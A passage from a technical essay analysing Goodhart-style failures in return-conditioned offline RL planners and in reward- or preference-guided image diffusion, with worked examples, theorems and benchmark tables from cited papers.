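*Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (2025) describes a system for deciding which notifications to send to users. Its network predicts the range of likely returns-to-go from the history so far, and the operator sets the target as a quantile of that range instead of a fixed number. The target adapts at every step and stays close to returns that the data support.

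Yang and Zhang instead train the planner to respond to higher targets with better actions. They use a Q-function, a learned estimate of the total future reward after taking an action in a given state. During training, the program changes the target slightly and compares the actions the planner proposes before and after the change. If the higher target leads to the action with the lower estimated reward, the planner incurs a penalty equal to the difference between the two estimates. Yang and Zhang prove that, as the target rises without limit, the planner approaches the action with the highest estimated reward, provided that the data cover all possible actions.

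This gives an impossible request a definite meaning, but makes the planner depend on the accuracy of the Q-function. Chen and colleagues conjectured that the Decision Transformer needs no special caution because it doesn't optimize a learned estimate and so can't exploit the estimate's errors. Yang and Zhang reduce this risk by penalizing only actions in the wrong order, so the planner gains nothing by pursuing an inflated estimate once the order is right. But at very high targets, their theorem implies that the planner goes back to maximizing the estimate, which could expose it to errors like those that produce adversarial textures.

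### Extrapolation from the input

The collapse at high targets is extremal Goodhart, specifically model insufficiency. Demski and Garrabrant's comparison with extrapolation applies almost literally, since the user enters a target outside the range the network was trained on.

The bell-curve test supports this. Suppose that actions and returns follow a joint Gaussian distribution and that actions cause the returns. The average action at a given return is then a linear function of that return, and a planner that has learned this function can extend it to any target. Its return will fall short of the target by a constant proportion. If the correlation between action and return is 0.9, the planner earns 81% of the target, with both measured from the average return. This shortfall is regressional, and raising the target would still raise the return. On Walker2d's medium-replay data, however, RvS's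 performance rose with the target and then dropped.

A causal explanation is tempting because a return is normally the result of a robot's actions, while here the user sets it in advance. Selection does avoid the failure. When Chen and colleagues trained a network to imitate only the best 10% of HalfCheetah's medium-replay data, with no target at all, it scored 40.8, compared with −0.4 for RvS with an expert target. But in an environment without chance, asking for a return within the data amounts to selecting the runs that earned it, and RvS handled such targets well. Setting the return in advance is therefore not enough to cause the collapse. (Chance can make even a target within the data misleading, for a different reason.)

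The most direct evidence comes from the regularizer, which adds only examples of what to do when the target is too high and leaves the network's architecture and the logged runs unchanged. On HalfCheetah's medium data, this raised the score from 16.2 to 40.7, so the lack of such examples must have caused most of the loss.

Model insufficiency describes a target that is achievable but missing from the data, such as the return of 2 in the junction example. With more data, the model could learn the correct response. A physically impossible target has no correct response, so the user can only hope for a sensible substitute. The regularizer provides one by falling back on the best logged behaviour.

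Return targets differ from the usual examples of extremal Goodhart because the extreme value exists only in the request. In the usual examples, the selected case does have an extreme value of the proxy. The pupil at the top of the list did get the highest mark, and strong classifier guidance does produce images that the classifier rates at nearly 100%. But when RvS received an expert's return as its target on HalfCheetah, it achieved about as much as random actions would. This makes the failure easier to notice than most, at least once the robot is moving, because the program already tracks the remaining target. If the remainder is higher than in any logged run at the same stage, the planner has left the range of its training data, and an engineer can stop it or lower the target before the run ends.

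## Lucky outcomes mistaken for good actions

A return-conditioned planner can also choose badly when its target is well within the training data. This happens when the return depends partly on chance. Suppose that a planner makes a single choice between two actions:

- Action A pays 10 with probability 0.01 and otherwise pays 1, so it earns 1.09 on average.
- Action B pays 10 with probability 0.05 and otherwise pays nothing, so it earns 0.5 on average.

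The logged runs contain both actions equally often, and the user sets a return target of 10. Guidance then weights each action by its probability of producing a return of 10, raised to the power w. Since B is five times as likely as A to pay 10, the chance of choosing B is

5^w / (1 + 5^w)

| Guidance scale (w) | Chance of choosing B | Chance of earning 10 | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.030 | 0.795 |
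| 1 | 0.833 | 0.043 | 0.598 |
| 3 | 0.992 | 0.050 | 0.505 |

These figures assume unlimited data, an exact model and a sampler that reaches the tilted distribution, so neither extrapolation nor network error can explain the loss. The logged returns of 10 are also accurate, but each required both an action and a lucky draw. Conditioning on a return of 10 treats both as the planner's choice, although the planner controls only the action.

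A lower target would solve the problem in this example. Only A ever gives a return of 1, so a planner with a target of 1 always chooses A and gets an average return of 1.09, almost twice what it gets with a target of 10 at w = 1. Choosing a good target therefore requires knowing how much each return depends on luck.

### How much chance a planner can tolerate

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example in which even a modest target fails. One action always gives a reward of 1. Another is a gamble that yields 1 half the time and a large loss otherwise, for an average of −2.5. When the user asks for 1, the planner imitates all the runs that earned 1, a third of which were gambles. It therefore averages −0.17, although the data includes the action that always yields 1.

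Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out when such planners succeed. They consider runs of H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and a target that counts down as rewards arrive. With unlimited data, the planner's average return falls short of the target by at most

ε (1/α + 2) H²

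where ε is the largest probability that a step departs from its usual outcome, and α is the share of logged runs that achieve the target. Suppose H is 10 and one step in a thousand goes unexpectedly. If 5% of logged runs achieve the target, the shortfall is at most 2.2 out of a possible 10. If only 1% do, the bound is 10.2, which guarantees nothing. The ratio ε/α matters because the rarer a return is, the more of the runs that achieved it may have done so by luck.

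When outcomes involve no chance (ε = 0) and the target is the best possible return, the planner acts optimally, provided that some logged runs achieved that return. But even a small amount of chance can make it choose a much worse action. In one of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, one action always yields 1 − ε, and the other yields 1 with probability ε and 0 otherwise. With ε = 0.01, a planner with a target of 1 chooses the second action, giving up a certain 0.99 for an average of 0.01.

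Lowering the target would fix that example too, but not every case. Suppose a good action gives a return of 1 with probability 0.9 and a bad one gives a return of 1 with probability 0.1, and the logged runs take the good action only a tenth of the time. Successful runs then contain the two actions equally often, so a planner with a target of 1 chooses each half the time and averages a return of 0.5, instead of the 0.9 it would get by always choosing the good action. Lowering the target to 0, the only other return in the data, would make the planner favour the bad action.

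This planner still does much better than the logged runs, which average 0.18. Stronger guidance would improve it further: at w = 2 it would choose the good action 90% of the time and earn 0.82. Guidance helps here because the better action is also more likely to achieve the target. In the example with actions A and B, the better action is less likely to achieve it, so whether strong guidance helps or harms depends on the choice of target.

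### Plans that depend on good luck

Luck can also enter partway through a run. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) describes a choice between an action that always returns 10 and one that returns 100 if an event with probability 0.01 follows, and 0 otherwise. A planner with a target return of 100 chooses the second action and averages 1.

The problem can be visible when a planner generates future states, with or without actions, because its route may include the unlikely event as though it were one of the planner's own moves. In *Cost-Aware Diffusion Active Search*, Banerjee and Schneider (2026) found something similar in simulated robots that search a grid for hidden objects using noisy sensors. Their first diffusion planner generated the robot's actions together with its future beliefs about where the objects were. The plans were too optimistic and failed to balance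 exploring new areas against checking promising ones. They call this optimism bias.

The remedy was to generate only the actions, given what the robot currently believes, and to change the reward that guides the plan. The new reward averages over the places where an object might be and the readings the sensor might give, instead of using the outcome of one logged search. A plan then gets a high rating only if it works across these possibilities.

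### Taking luck out of the target

Paster and colleagues prove a general condition for a target to be reliably achievable. Knowing that a run met the target must not change the probabilities of how the environment responded to the actions. A return of 10 fails this condition in the two-action example, because a run that earned 10 must have had a lucky draw.

Their method, ESPER, replaces each run's return with one that meets the condition:

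1. One network sorts the logged runs into clusters. Its training favours clusters that help to predict the actions, and penalizes clusters that help another network to predict the environment's next state.
2. The program calculates the average return of each cluster.
3. The planner trains as usual, but each run carries its cluster's average return instead of its own.

Ideally, the clusters in the two-action example would be the runs with A and the runs with B, with returns of 1.09 and 0.5. A user who asked for 1.09 would then always get A.

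On the gambling task, ESPER earned the maximum of 1, while the Decision Transformer's best result over a range of targets was −0.02. On a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, ESPER won 81% of games and the Decision Transformer won 57%. Training on all 5 million logged steps instead of 5% of them did not help the Decision Transformer. ESPER needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and Paster and colleagues warn that its clustering can be sensitive to training settings.

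Yang and colleagues object that ESPER ignores chance in the rewards themselves, and that it can merge two very different behaviours that happen to have the same average return. Their alternative conditions the planner on a learned summary of the run's future, z. They require z to carry no information about the next reward r or the next state s′ beyond what the history h and the current action a already provide:

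I(r; z | h, a) = 0 and I(s′; z | h, a) = 0

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about another. The summary can still describe what the planner will do. To act, the program draws many possible values of z, estimates the average return that follows from each, and gives the planner the value with the highest estimate. Yang and colleagues prove that the planner then achieves the predicted return on average, if the networks are exact and the environment behaves as it did in the data.

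Their method came close to the best possible result in the example where logged runs rarely take the good action. They also tested it on FrozenLake, a game where the player can slip on ice. When the data came from a player who made many random moves, the Decision Transformer did little better than plain imitation, while their method still performed reasonably well. Their method doesn't solve the separate problem of combining parts of different runs into a better one.

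Ajay and colleagues suggest conditioning the Decision Diffuser on predicted future states instead of returns. Reaching a particular state can also depend on luck, so the future states would need the same kind of filtering as the returns.

### Tests without much chance

In a deterministic environment, repeating a successful run's actions from the same starting point earns the same return. Imitating success is therefore safe there, even if the original run found those actions by accident. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' result still holds when starting positions are random, because the planner observes where it starts.

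Paster and colleagues point out that most standard tests, including the D4RL robot tasks and Atari games, are deterministic or nearly so, which means a planner can do well on them without distinguishing lucky outcomes from good actions. Many practical tasks, such as driving a car or holding a conversation, are less predictable.

Ajay and colleagues' main tests were nearly deterministic in this way, so they added a more random one. A simulated arm had to push a red cube to a green circle within 60 steps. At each step, the environment had probability p of replacing the planner's action with a random one. They collected new data for each value of p and compared the Decision Diffuser with three other methods. Behavioural cloning imitates the logged actions without any target. Diffuser is an earlier diffusion planner that follows the gradient of a learned return estimate. Conservative Q-learning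 (CQL) learns a deliberately cautious Q-function. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts.

| p | Behavioural cloning | Decision Diffuser | Diffuser | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.2 | 84.7 | 72.4 | 73.2 |
| 0.05 | 49.3 | 77.3 | 63.2 | 61.8 |
| 0.10 | 25.8 | 53.2 | 52.3 | 51.2 |
| 0.15 | 15.1 | 41.3 | 41.6 | 42.2 |

Ajay and colleagues attribute the Decision Diffuser's decline to luck in the logged runs. The decline alone is weak evidence for this, because random actions make the task harder for every method. The Decision Diffuser lost 43 percentage points, but behavioural cloning, which has no target, lost almost as many, at 40.

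The Decision Diffuser's lead over CQL is more informative. It grew from 11.5 points to 15.5 at p = 0.05, then fell to 2.0 and finally to −0.9. Luck could explain why the lead disappeared, but so could the network that infers actions from planned states, because actions no longer reliably determine the next state. A better test would repeat the experiment at several values of the guidance scale w. If luck is distorting the plans, as in the two-action example, raising w should do more harm as p increases.

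### When imitating success is safe

A recent theorem seems to contradict the two-action example. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that when each run either succeeds or fails, exactly imitating the actions in successful runs never lowers a planner's success rate, even when chance affects the outcome.

The theorem also shows how large the improvement is. For a single choice, the success rate rises by a proportion equal to

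(standard deviation of success probability / mean success probability)²

where both quantities are calculated over the actions in the logged runs. Russo calls this action-influence. It also equals the amount by which the planner's choices change, measured by the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. If two equally common actions succeed with probabilities of 0.495 and 0.505, the success rate rises only from 0.5 to 0.50005, which is 1% of the possible gain. Russo concludes that the method is conservative, and that when it fails, it does so by hardly changing anything.

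This theorem holds in the two-action example if success means earning 10. The success probabilities are 0.01 and 0.05, with mean 0.03 and standard deviation 0.02, so the action-influence is 0.44. At w = 1, the chance of earning 10 rises by 44%, from 0.030 to 0.043. The theorem guarantees an improvement in whatever counts as success, but the user wanted a high average return, and earning 10 is only a proxy for that.

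Russo also describes a definition of success that matches the goal. It divides each return by the maximum, which gives a number between 0 and 1, and labels the run a success with that probability. In the example, a run that earned 10 is always a success, and a run that earned 1 is a success one time in ten. A then succeeds with probability 0.109 and B with probability 0.05. Conditioning on these labels at w = 1 raises the average return from 0.795 to 0.904.

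Russo's theorem covers only w = 1, but *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* proves a related result for stronger guidance. Sampling from the tilted distribution at any positive w does at least as well as the logged behaviour, provided that actions with higher average returns are at least as likely to meet the condition as those with lower ones. Russo's labels satisfy this requirement, and at w = 3 they raise the average return in the example to 1.038. A target of 10 violates it, because B has the lower average return but is more likely to return 10. Raising w increases the effect of a condition, whether helpful or harmful.

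People often define success as a return above some threshold. Russo illustrates this with a choice among 100 actions. One action reliably earns about 0.9, while the other 99 average 0.5 but often earn close to 0 or 1. A moderately high threshold picks out the reliable action more sharply than Russo's labels do. If the threshold is too high, the reliable action seldom passes it and the volatile ones pass more often, so the average return falls below that of the logged behaviour.

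In Russo's formula for this trade-off, the gain from a proxy divided by the gain from the matching labels equals the ratio of the square roots of their action-influences, multiplied by the correlation between the two ways of rating actions. In the two-action example, the first factor is 1.8 and the correlation is −1. The target of 10 separates the actions more sharply than Russo's labels do, but ranks them in the wrong order.

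### Causal or regressional

This failure could be regressional, since one run's return is a noisy measurement of how good its actions were, so selecting high returns also selects for luck. It is not extremal, because the target is within the data and more data doesn't help.

The average return falls in the two-action example because B's payoffs vary much more than A's, so selecting for luck favours B, the worse action. If luck affected every action equally, the result would be a simple shortfall, as in the bell-curve test of return targets.

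A causal reading starts from the fact that a logged run labelled 10 did collect 10, whereas a pupil with a lucky exam mark understands less than the mark suggests. During training, the return is a result of the run. When the robot acts, the user sets the return in advance, and it can affect the outcome only through the robot's actions. This resembles the teacher who alters marks in the register, though a return target does have some influence on what happens.

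Yang and colleagues' example helps to separate the regressional and causal readings. A planner that generates states rates whole routes, including the states along the way. The route through the unlikely event yields a reward of 100 every time, so its rating contains no noise and the failure can't be regressional. The failure is causal, because the planner can't make the event happen. When a planner rates only actions, as in the two-action example, the regressional description gives the same numbers, and either label is defensible. The causal label is still better if the goal is the reward that the robot collects, because the logged returns measure that reward exactly.

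Training a planner to imitate selected runs, instead of steering it towards a return, doesn't remove the problem. In the example with a rare good action, Yang and colleagues trained a planner to imitate only the successful runs, and its preference between the actions was as weak as the return-conditioned planner's. The harm therefore comes from acting on the selected runs, and the guidance formula only strengthens the effect.

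Hidden information produces a more clearly causal failure. Suppose a bridge is open on half of all days, and the logged driver knows which days. The driver crosses when it is open and earns 10, and otherwise takes a detour and earns 6. Every logged crossing earns 10, so there is no luck to average out. But a planner without this information would average only 5 by always trying to cross, because it would earn nothing when the bridge is closed.

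*Shaking the foundations* (2021) uses the term "delusion" for a related error, in which a model takes its own actions as evidence about facts it can't observe. For example, such a model would infer from its own choice to cross that the bridge must be open. The paper's remedy is to treat each chosen action as an intervention, so that the model learns only from what happens next. This requires knowing which things cause which, and that can't always be learned from a log of states, actions and returns. Ajay and colleagues acknowledge that the Decision Diffuser could suffer from such delusions when it can't observe everything that matters.

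## Errors that the scores do not show

A planner that relies on luck earns less than the user asked for, and an over-saturated picture looks garish, so people can notice both failures. Regressional Goodhart is harder to notice because the output is fine and only its rating is wrong.

### Good pictures with inflated ratings

Suppose that the quality of a picture, G, follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A reward model's rating, M, equals G plus independent Gaussian noise with variance 0.5. Under ideal reward guidance, which multiplies each picture's probability by exp(λM), the averages become

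E[G] = λ and E[M] = 1.5λ

At λ = 4, the average rating is 6 and the average quality is 4. These pictures are excellent, since only about one unguided picture in 30,000 has a quality of 4 or more. Stronger guidance would improve them further. Nobody who inspects them will find an artifact, because the noise that makes up a third of the rating is an error in the reward model, not a flaw in the pictures.

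Demski and Garrabrant consider this the easiest kind of Goodhart effect to beat, because Bayes' rule corrects it. Here this means multiplying every rating by two thirds, which turns 6 into 4. An engineer can do this only after measuring the noise, which requires some pictures of known quality.

Without the correction, comparisons between systems can be misleading. Suppose a second system uses a worse reward model, with a noise variance of 2, and guides at λ = 3. Its pictures have an average rating of 9 but an average quality of only 3. A buyer who compares ratings will choose the second system and get worse pictures.

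The noise may also depend on the quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, by Adrien Majka and El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi, works out the Gaussian case in which the two have a covariance of c. With the variances of the first example, the genuine share of a very high rating is

(1 + c) / (1.5 + 2c)

This is 67% for independent noise, 62.5% at c = 0.25 and 75% at c = −0.25. As with independent noise, quality keeps rising with the rating, but the correlation between the two shrinks towards zero among the top-rated pictures. The rating then hardly helps to rank these pictures, but all of them are good. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign form of Goodhart's law.

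### Rare, very large errors

The outcome can be worse when very large errors are more common than a bell curve allows. El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied a case in which quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the probability density of an error of size x falls off as x^−β, which is called a power law. An error that is already known to exceed x then has an average size of

x + x/(β − 2)

If β = 3.5 and we keep only pictures rated above 4, perfect pictures (G = 1) need an error of at least 3 to be selected. Those selected have an average error of 5 and an average rating of 6. Worthless pictures (G = 0) need an error of at least 4, so those selected have an average rating of about 6.7. Among the selected pictures, a higher rating therefore suggests lower quality. As the threshold rises, average quality first improves, then falls back to its level without selection.

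A high overall correlation between proxy and goal gives little protection against errors among the top-rated outputs. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb, a correlation of 0.99 makes it unwise to select fewer than the top 14% of outputs. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The danger disappears if quality has a heavier tail than the errors, because an output with an extremely high rating is then usually extremely good.

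These results describe selection above a threshold, and they don't carry over directly to guidance. Multiplying probabilities by exp(λM) is the same as multiplying them by exp(λG) and then by exp(λ × noise), whatever the distribution of the noise. If the errors are independent of quality and have some upper limit, ideal reward guidance improves quality just as much as it would with a perfect reward model. The ratings may be absurdly inflated, but the pictures are not worse. (With a true power law, which has no upper limit, the tilted distribution doesn't exist.)

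Guidance does harm when the reward model makes its large errors mainly on bad pictures. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 unguided pictures are sound, with a quality of 1 and a correct rating of 1. The other one is broken, with a quality of 0, but the reward model rates it 5.

| λ | Share of broken pictures | Average rating | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 5% | 1.21 | 0.95 |
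| 2 | 75% | 4.00 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 99% | 4.98 | 0.01 |

Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse a smoother version, in which low quality makes large errors more likely. As the rating threshold rises, average quality falls to its minimum. It falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail, because very large errors then come almost entirely from the worst outputs.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a system that recommends content to a user. The proxy underestimated how far the user's tastes would shift towards whatever the system recommended. Across 100,000 settings of the system, the proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the setting with the highest proxy value scored 986 on the goal, while the best setting scored 56,539.

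Errors scattered at random among ordinary outputs are a regressional Goodhart effect, however large they are. If the errors belong to a recognisable kind of output, such as broken pictures, the proxy relates to the goal differently for that kind, and the effect is closer to extremal Goodhart. In either case the average rating keeps rising, so someone who watches only the rating will see steady progress.

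### Preference scores that rise with the guidance scale

Image researchers often rely on preference models, networks trained on people's choices between pictures. *Guidance Matters* (2026) examines how these models respond to CFG. The team used Stable Diffusion XL to generate pictures for the prompt "An astronaut riding a horse" at four guidance scales, then rated them with HPS v2, a widely used preference model.

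| Guidance scale (w) | HPS v2 rating |
|---|---|
| 5.5 | 31.45 |
| 10 | 32.23 |
| 15 | 32.57 |
| 20 | 32.60 |

The rating kept rising even at the higher scales, where the picture had begun to deteriorate. It rose by 1.15 in total, which is more than the gap between the averages for ordinary CFG (28.51) and the best of eight newer guidance methods (29.31) on a set of 100 prompts.

Colour is part of the reason. CFG over-saturates pictures at high scales, and people tend to like vivid colour, so a model trained on their choices learns to rate it highly. The team tested this by changing the saturation of 20 real photographs. HPS v2 ratings rose significantly with saturation for 14 of them, as did ratings from ImageReward, another preference model. The test did not involve guidance, so the preference for colour comes from the scoring models.

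Some of the rise is genuine, however, because stronger guidance makes pictures fit their prompts better. On GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether pictures contain the requested objects, numbers and colours, plain CFG scored 55.8% at w = 5.5 and between 56.1% and 59.6% at the higher scales the team tried. A preference model's single score combines this gain with the model's bias towards colourful images, and so hides any damage to the picture.

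In this case the optimization happens when a researcher picks the guidance scale or method with the highest HPS v2 score, since the sampler never used HPS v2. The scorer's link between colour and appeal holds for ordinary pictures but fails for garish ones, so choosing by its score leads to extremal Goodhart.

### Comparing methods at equal strength

If a higher guidance scale raises preference scores by itself, a new method can appear to be an improvement just by guiding harder. *Guidance Matters* therefore calculates an effective guidance scale for each method. Let D* be the method's prediction at some step, and Δ the difference D_cond − D_uncond. The effective scale at that step is

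w_eff = ((D* − D_uncond) · Δ) / (Δ · Δ)

The effective scale, w_eff, measures how far the method moves in the direction CFG would move. Suppose D_uncond is (0.3, −0.1), Δ is (0.1, −0.1) and the new method predicts (0.9, −0.5). The method has moved by (0.6, −0.4), which is 5Δ plus a remainder of (0.1, 0.1) at right angles to Δ. Its effective scale is therefore 5, and only the remainder is movement that CFG could not have produced. The team averages w_eff over all steps, then compares the method with plain CFG at that scale.

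The table shows results for Stable Diffusion XL on 3,200 prompts. A win rate is the percentage of prompts for which a scorer rated the method's picture higher than plain CFG's. The last column averages the win rates from five scorers.

| Method | Effective scale | HPS v2 win rate, CFG at w = 5.5 | HPS v2 win rate, CFG at equal scale | Five-scorer average, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Sampling | 12.4 | 91 | 72 | 70 → 62 |
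| CFG++ | 9.1 | 83 | 66 | 61 → 53 |
| SAG | 7.4 | 80 | 64 | 60 → 53 |
| SEG | 6.1 | 70 | 66 | 52 → 49 |
| PAG | 6.0 | 68 | 65 | 53 → 51 |
| TDG | 8.3 | 67 | 47 | 56 → 48 |
| FreeU | 7.4 | 63 | 50 | 47 → 42 |
| APG | 13.3 | 18 | 19 | 41 → 41 |

All eight methods guided harder than the CFG setting they were meant to improve on. SAG, SEG and PAG, for example, guide away from a prediction made with the network's attention blurred or disturbed. Much of this guidance lies along Δ, so it adds to the guidance scale. At equal guidance strength, most of the methods were about as good as plain CFG on average. Z-Sampling, which alternates guided denoising with steps back towards noise, remained clearly better.

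Matching the average scale doesn't make the comparison entirely fair, because it ignores when guidance is applied, and guidance has different effects at different noise levels. The scorers are also still biased. APG, which Sadat and colleagues designed to reduce saturation, loses about four comparisons in five on HPS v2 at either scale, probably in part because its colours are more natural. A low win rate from such a scorer is poor evidence that people would find the pictures worse.

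The LAION aesthetics predictor was the least biased of the five scorers, and it often rated the weaker CFG setting higher. But it rates a picture without using the prompt, so it can't detect a picture of the wrong thing. The average rating from PickScore, another preference model, did not keep rising with the guidance scale. In direct comparisons, however, PickScore still tended to rate the stronger CFG setting higher, though less than HPS v2 did. The newer HPSv3 is also biased towards stronger CFG, and win rates for all eight methods fell by 1 to 12 points when the team used HPSv3 to compare them at equal strength.

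Developers can try to train the bias out. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a preference model trained on about 5 million pairs of votes. During training, the program randomly changes the pictures' brightness, contrast and saturation and adds pixel noise, but keeps the votes the same. This should make the model rely less on these features. This method only helps with biases the developers already know about.

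### A method designed to be empty

The team invented one method in the table, transcendent diffusion guidance (TDG), to show how easily a worthless method can succeed. TDG replaces a random half of the prompt's tokens with blanks and has the network make a third prediction from this weakened prompt. It then guides away from both the unconditional prediction and the weakened one. The paper's plausible rationale is that CFG can only move along a line, whereas a third prediction lets the sampler search a plane.

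The team chose TDG's two settings by trying a grid of values and keeping those with the best HPS v2 win rate against CFG. For Stable Diffusion XL, one setting multiplies the guidance scale by 1.8, so the two guidance terms have a combined weight of 9.9, compared with 5.5 for the CFG baseline. TDG won 67% of HPS v2 comparisons against that baseline, but 47% against CFG at the same effective scale.

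TDG may have some benefit of its own, since it scored 58.3% on GenEval and CFG at equal guidance strength scored 57.2%. But this difference is small, and almost all of TDG's apparent advantage on HPS v2 came from stronger guidance, which a user could have had by raising CFG's guidance scale.

### Researchers as the second agent

The designer of a guidance method could be the second agent that adversarial Goodhart requires. The designer may want a publishable result, while reviewers and users want better pictures and choose between methods by preference score.

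Manheim and Garrabrant call the version without incentives Campbell's law, after an older observation that numbers used for social decisions come under pressures that corrupt them. Here, the designer's method is chosen for vivid colour or anything else that raises HPS v2 without improving a picture. If journals and conferences reward high scores, the case is closer to a cobra effect, of the non-causal kind when the designer only selects among settings.

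Neither version requires an intention to deceive. Under Campbell's law, the agent has to know which metric the others will use and have a different goal from theirs. Anyone who tunes a method for HPS v2 meets the first condition. But a designer who wants better pictures and trusts HPS v2 shares the users' goal and makes the same mistake as they do, so the effect is extremal Goodhart with no adversary. One way to tell the two cases apart is to see whether designers who learn that their gains came from a higher guidance scale change the method or the scorer, as someone who wants better pictures would, or carry on because they only want a high score.

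The win rates don't show what any designer intended. Several of the methods increase the effective scale as a by-product of their formulas, and their designers may not have noticed. Publication could also inflate scores without any gaming, if people try many ideas and only the highest-scoring ones appear in print. TDG's designers knowingly exploited the metric, but they did so openly, to expose the problem.

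Among the failures of guided generators, tuning to a known metric is the clearest candidate for adversarial Goodhart because it is the only one that involves a real second agent. The label fits when a designer knowingly exploits the scorer's bias, and could look for another weakness if the scorer were repaired.

### Measures that share the guide's faults

Almost since guidance was introduced, researchers have worried that it might inflate the scores used to evaluate it. The Inception Score, a common measure of image quality, is high when a classifier is confident about each picture and the pictures together cover many classes. Classifier guidance makes pictures easier to classify, so it raises this score almost by design. FID also relies on features from an image classifier, so the same worry applies to it. This worry was one reason Ho and Salimans developed a form of guidance that uses no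 classifier.

CFG produced a similar trade-off between the two measures, as their results on ImageNet at 128 × 128 pixels show.

| Guidance scale (w) | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 1.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 2 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 5 | 21.53 | 421 |

This shows that a sampler can raise the Inception Score without attacking a classifier, though it doesn't rule out that classifier gradients also inflate the score. The score is also a poor guide to the best guidance scale, since it was still rising at w = 5, where FID was almost nine times its best value. Nor does the score detect a loss of variety within a class. A thousand identical pictures of a malamute can get the same Inception Score as a thousand different ones if the classifier labels them all with equal confidence.

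In *GLIDE*, Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) found a more direct case of guidance inflating an evaluation score. They steered one text-to-image model with either CFG or the gradient of CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a prompt, and also used a CLIP model to evaluate the results. CLIP guidance raised the CLIP score much more than CFG did, but people preferred the CFG pictures. The table gives chess-style (Elo) ratings based on their votes, with each method at its best guidance scale.

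| Guidance | Realism | Match to caption |
|---|---|---|
| None | −88.6 | −106.2 |
| CLIP | −73.2 | 29.3 |
| CFG | 82.7 | 110.9 |

CLIP guidance made pictures fit their captions better than no guidance, but not as well as CFG, even though caption fit is what the CLIP score is supposed to measure. Nichol and colleagues suspected that CLIP guidance was producing adversarial examples for the CLIP model used in the evaluation. The guide was a separate CLIP network trained on noisy images, so evaluating with a different network was not enough to remove the shared weakness.

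The first example, where the pictures have an average rating of 6 and a true quality of 4, shows why a second scorer's errors should be independent of the first's. Suppose guidance doesn't use the second scorer, and both have a noise variance of 0.5. If their errors are independent, the second scorer gives the pictures an average rating of 4, which is correct. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, it gives them 5.6. The scorers then almost agree, which looks like confirmation even though both ratings are much too high.

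Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several metrics to make a more robust proxy, but this has the same limit, because averaging reduces the errors that scorers make separately but not the ones they share. Suppose that guidance uses the average of four such scorers, again at λ = 4. The true quality is still 4, but the average rating is 4.5 if the errors are independent and 5.7 if each pair has a correlation of 0.8.

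Preference models share errors. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) edited 40 features of 100 faces one at a time and recorded how the ratings changed. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the rating for four of the five preference models they tested: 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS. A user who guided with one of these four models and checked the result with another would miss this bias. The correlation was weaker for ImageReward, at 0.30. Attractiveness was not among the strongest correlations for CLIP or the LAION aesthetics predictor, neither of which learned from human preferences.

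People have the bias too. Mannering and colleagues asked 47 participants to rank faces that they believed were all AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Participants tended to give higher ranks to the faces they found more attractive, even among the real photographs. They did this whether they were told to rank by image quality or by aesthetic preference, though the effect was smaller for quality.

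The bias is large enough to affect leaderboards that rank image models by public vote. In simulations based on the participants' rankings, attractive AI-generated faces beat less attractive real photographs by about 124 points on a chess-style rating scale. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by only about 12 points, although the gap in attractiveness was also smaller. A developer could therefore raise a model's rank by making its faces more attractive.

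Human votes are not an independent check on a model trained on human votes. This may not matter to a user who wants pictures that people like, but it matters to one who asks for an unattractive face. Mannering and colleagues found that generators tuned to human preferences can override such a request. A better check would have a different source of error. One option is to ask people whether the picture shows what the prompt described, rather than which picture they prefer.
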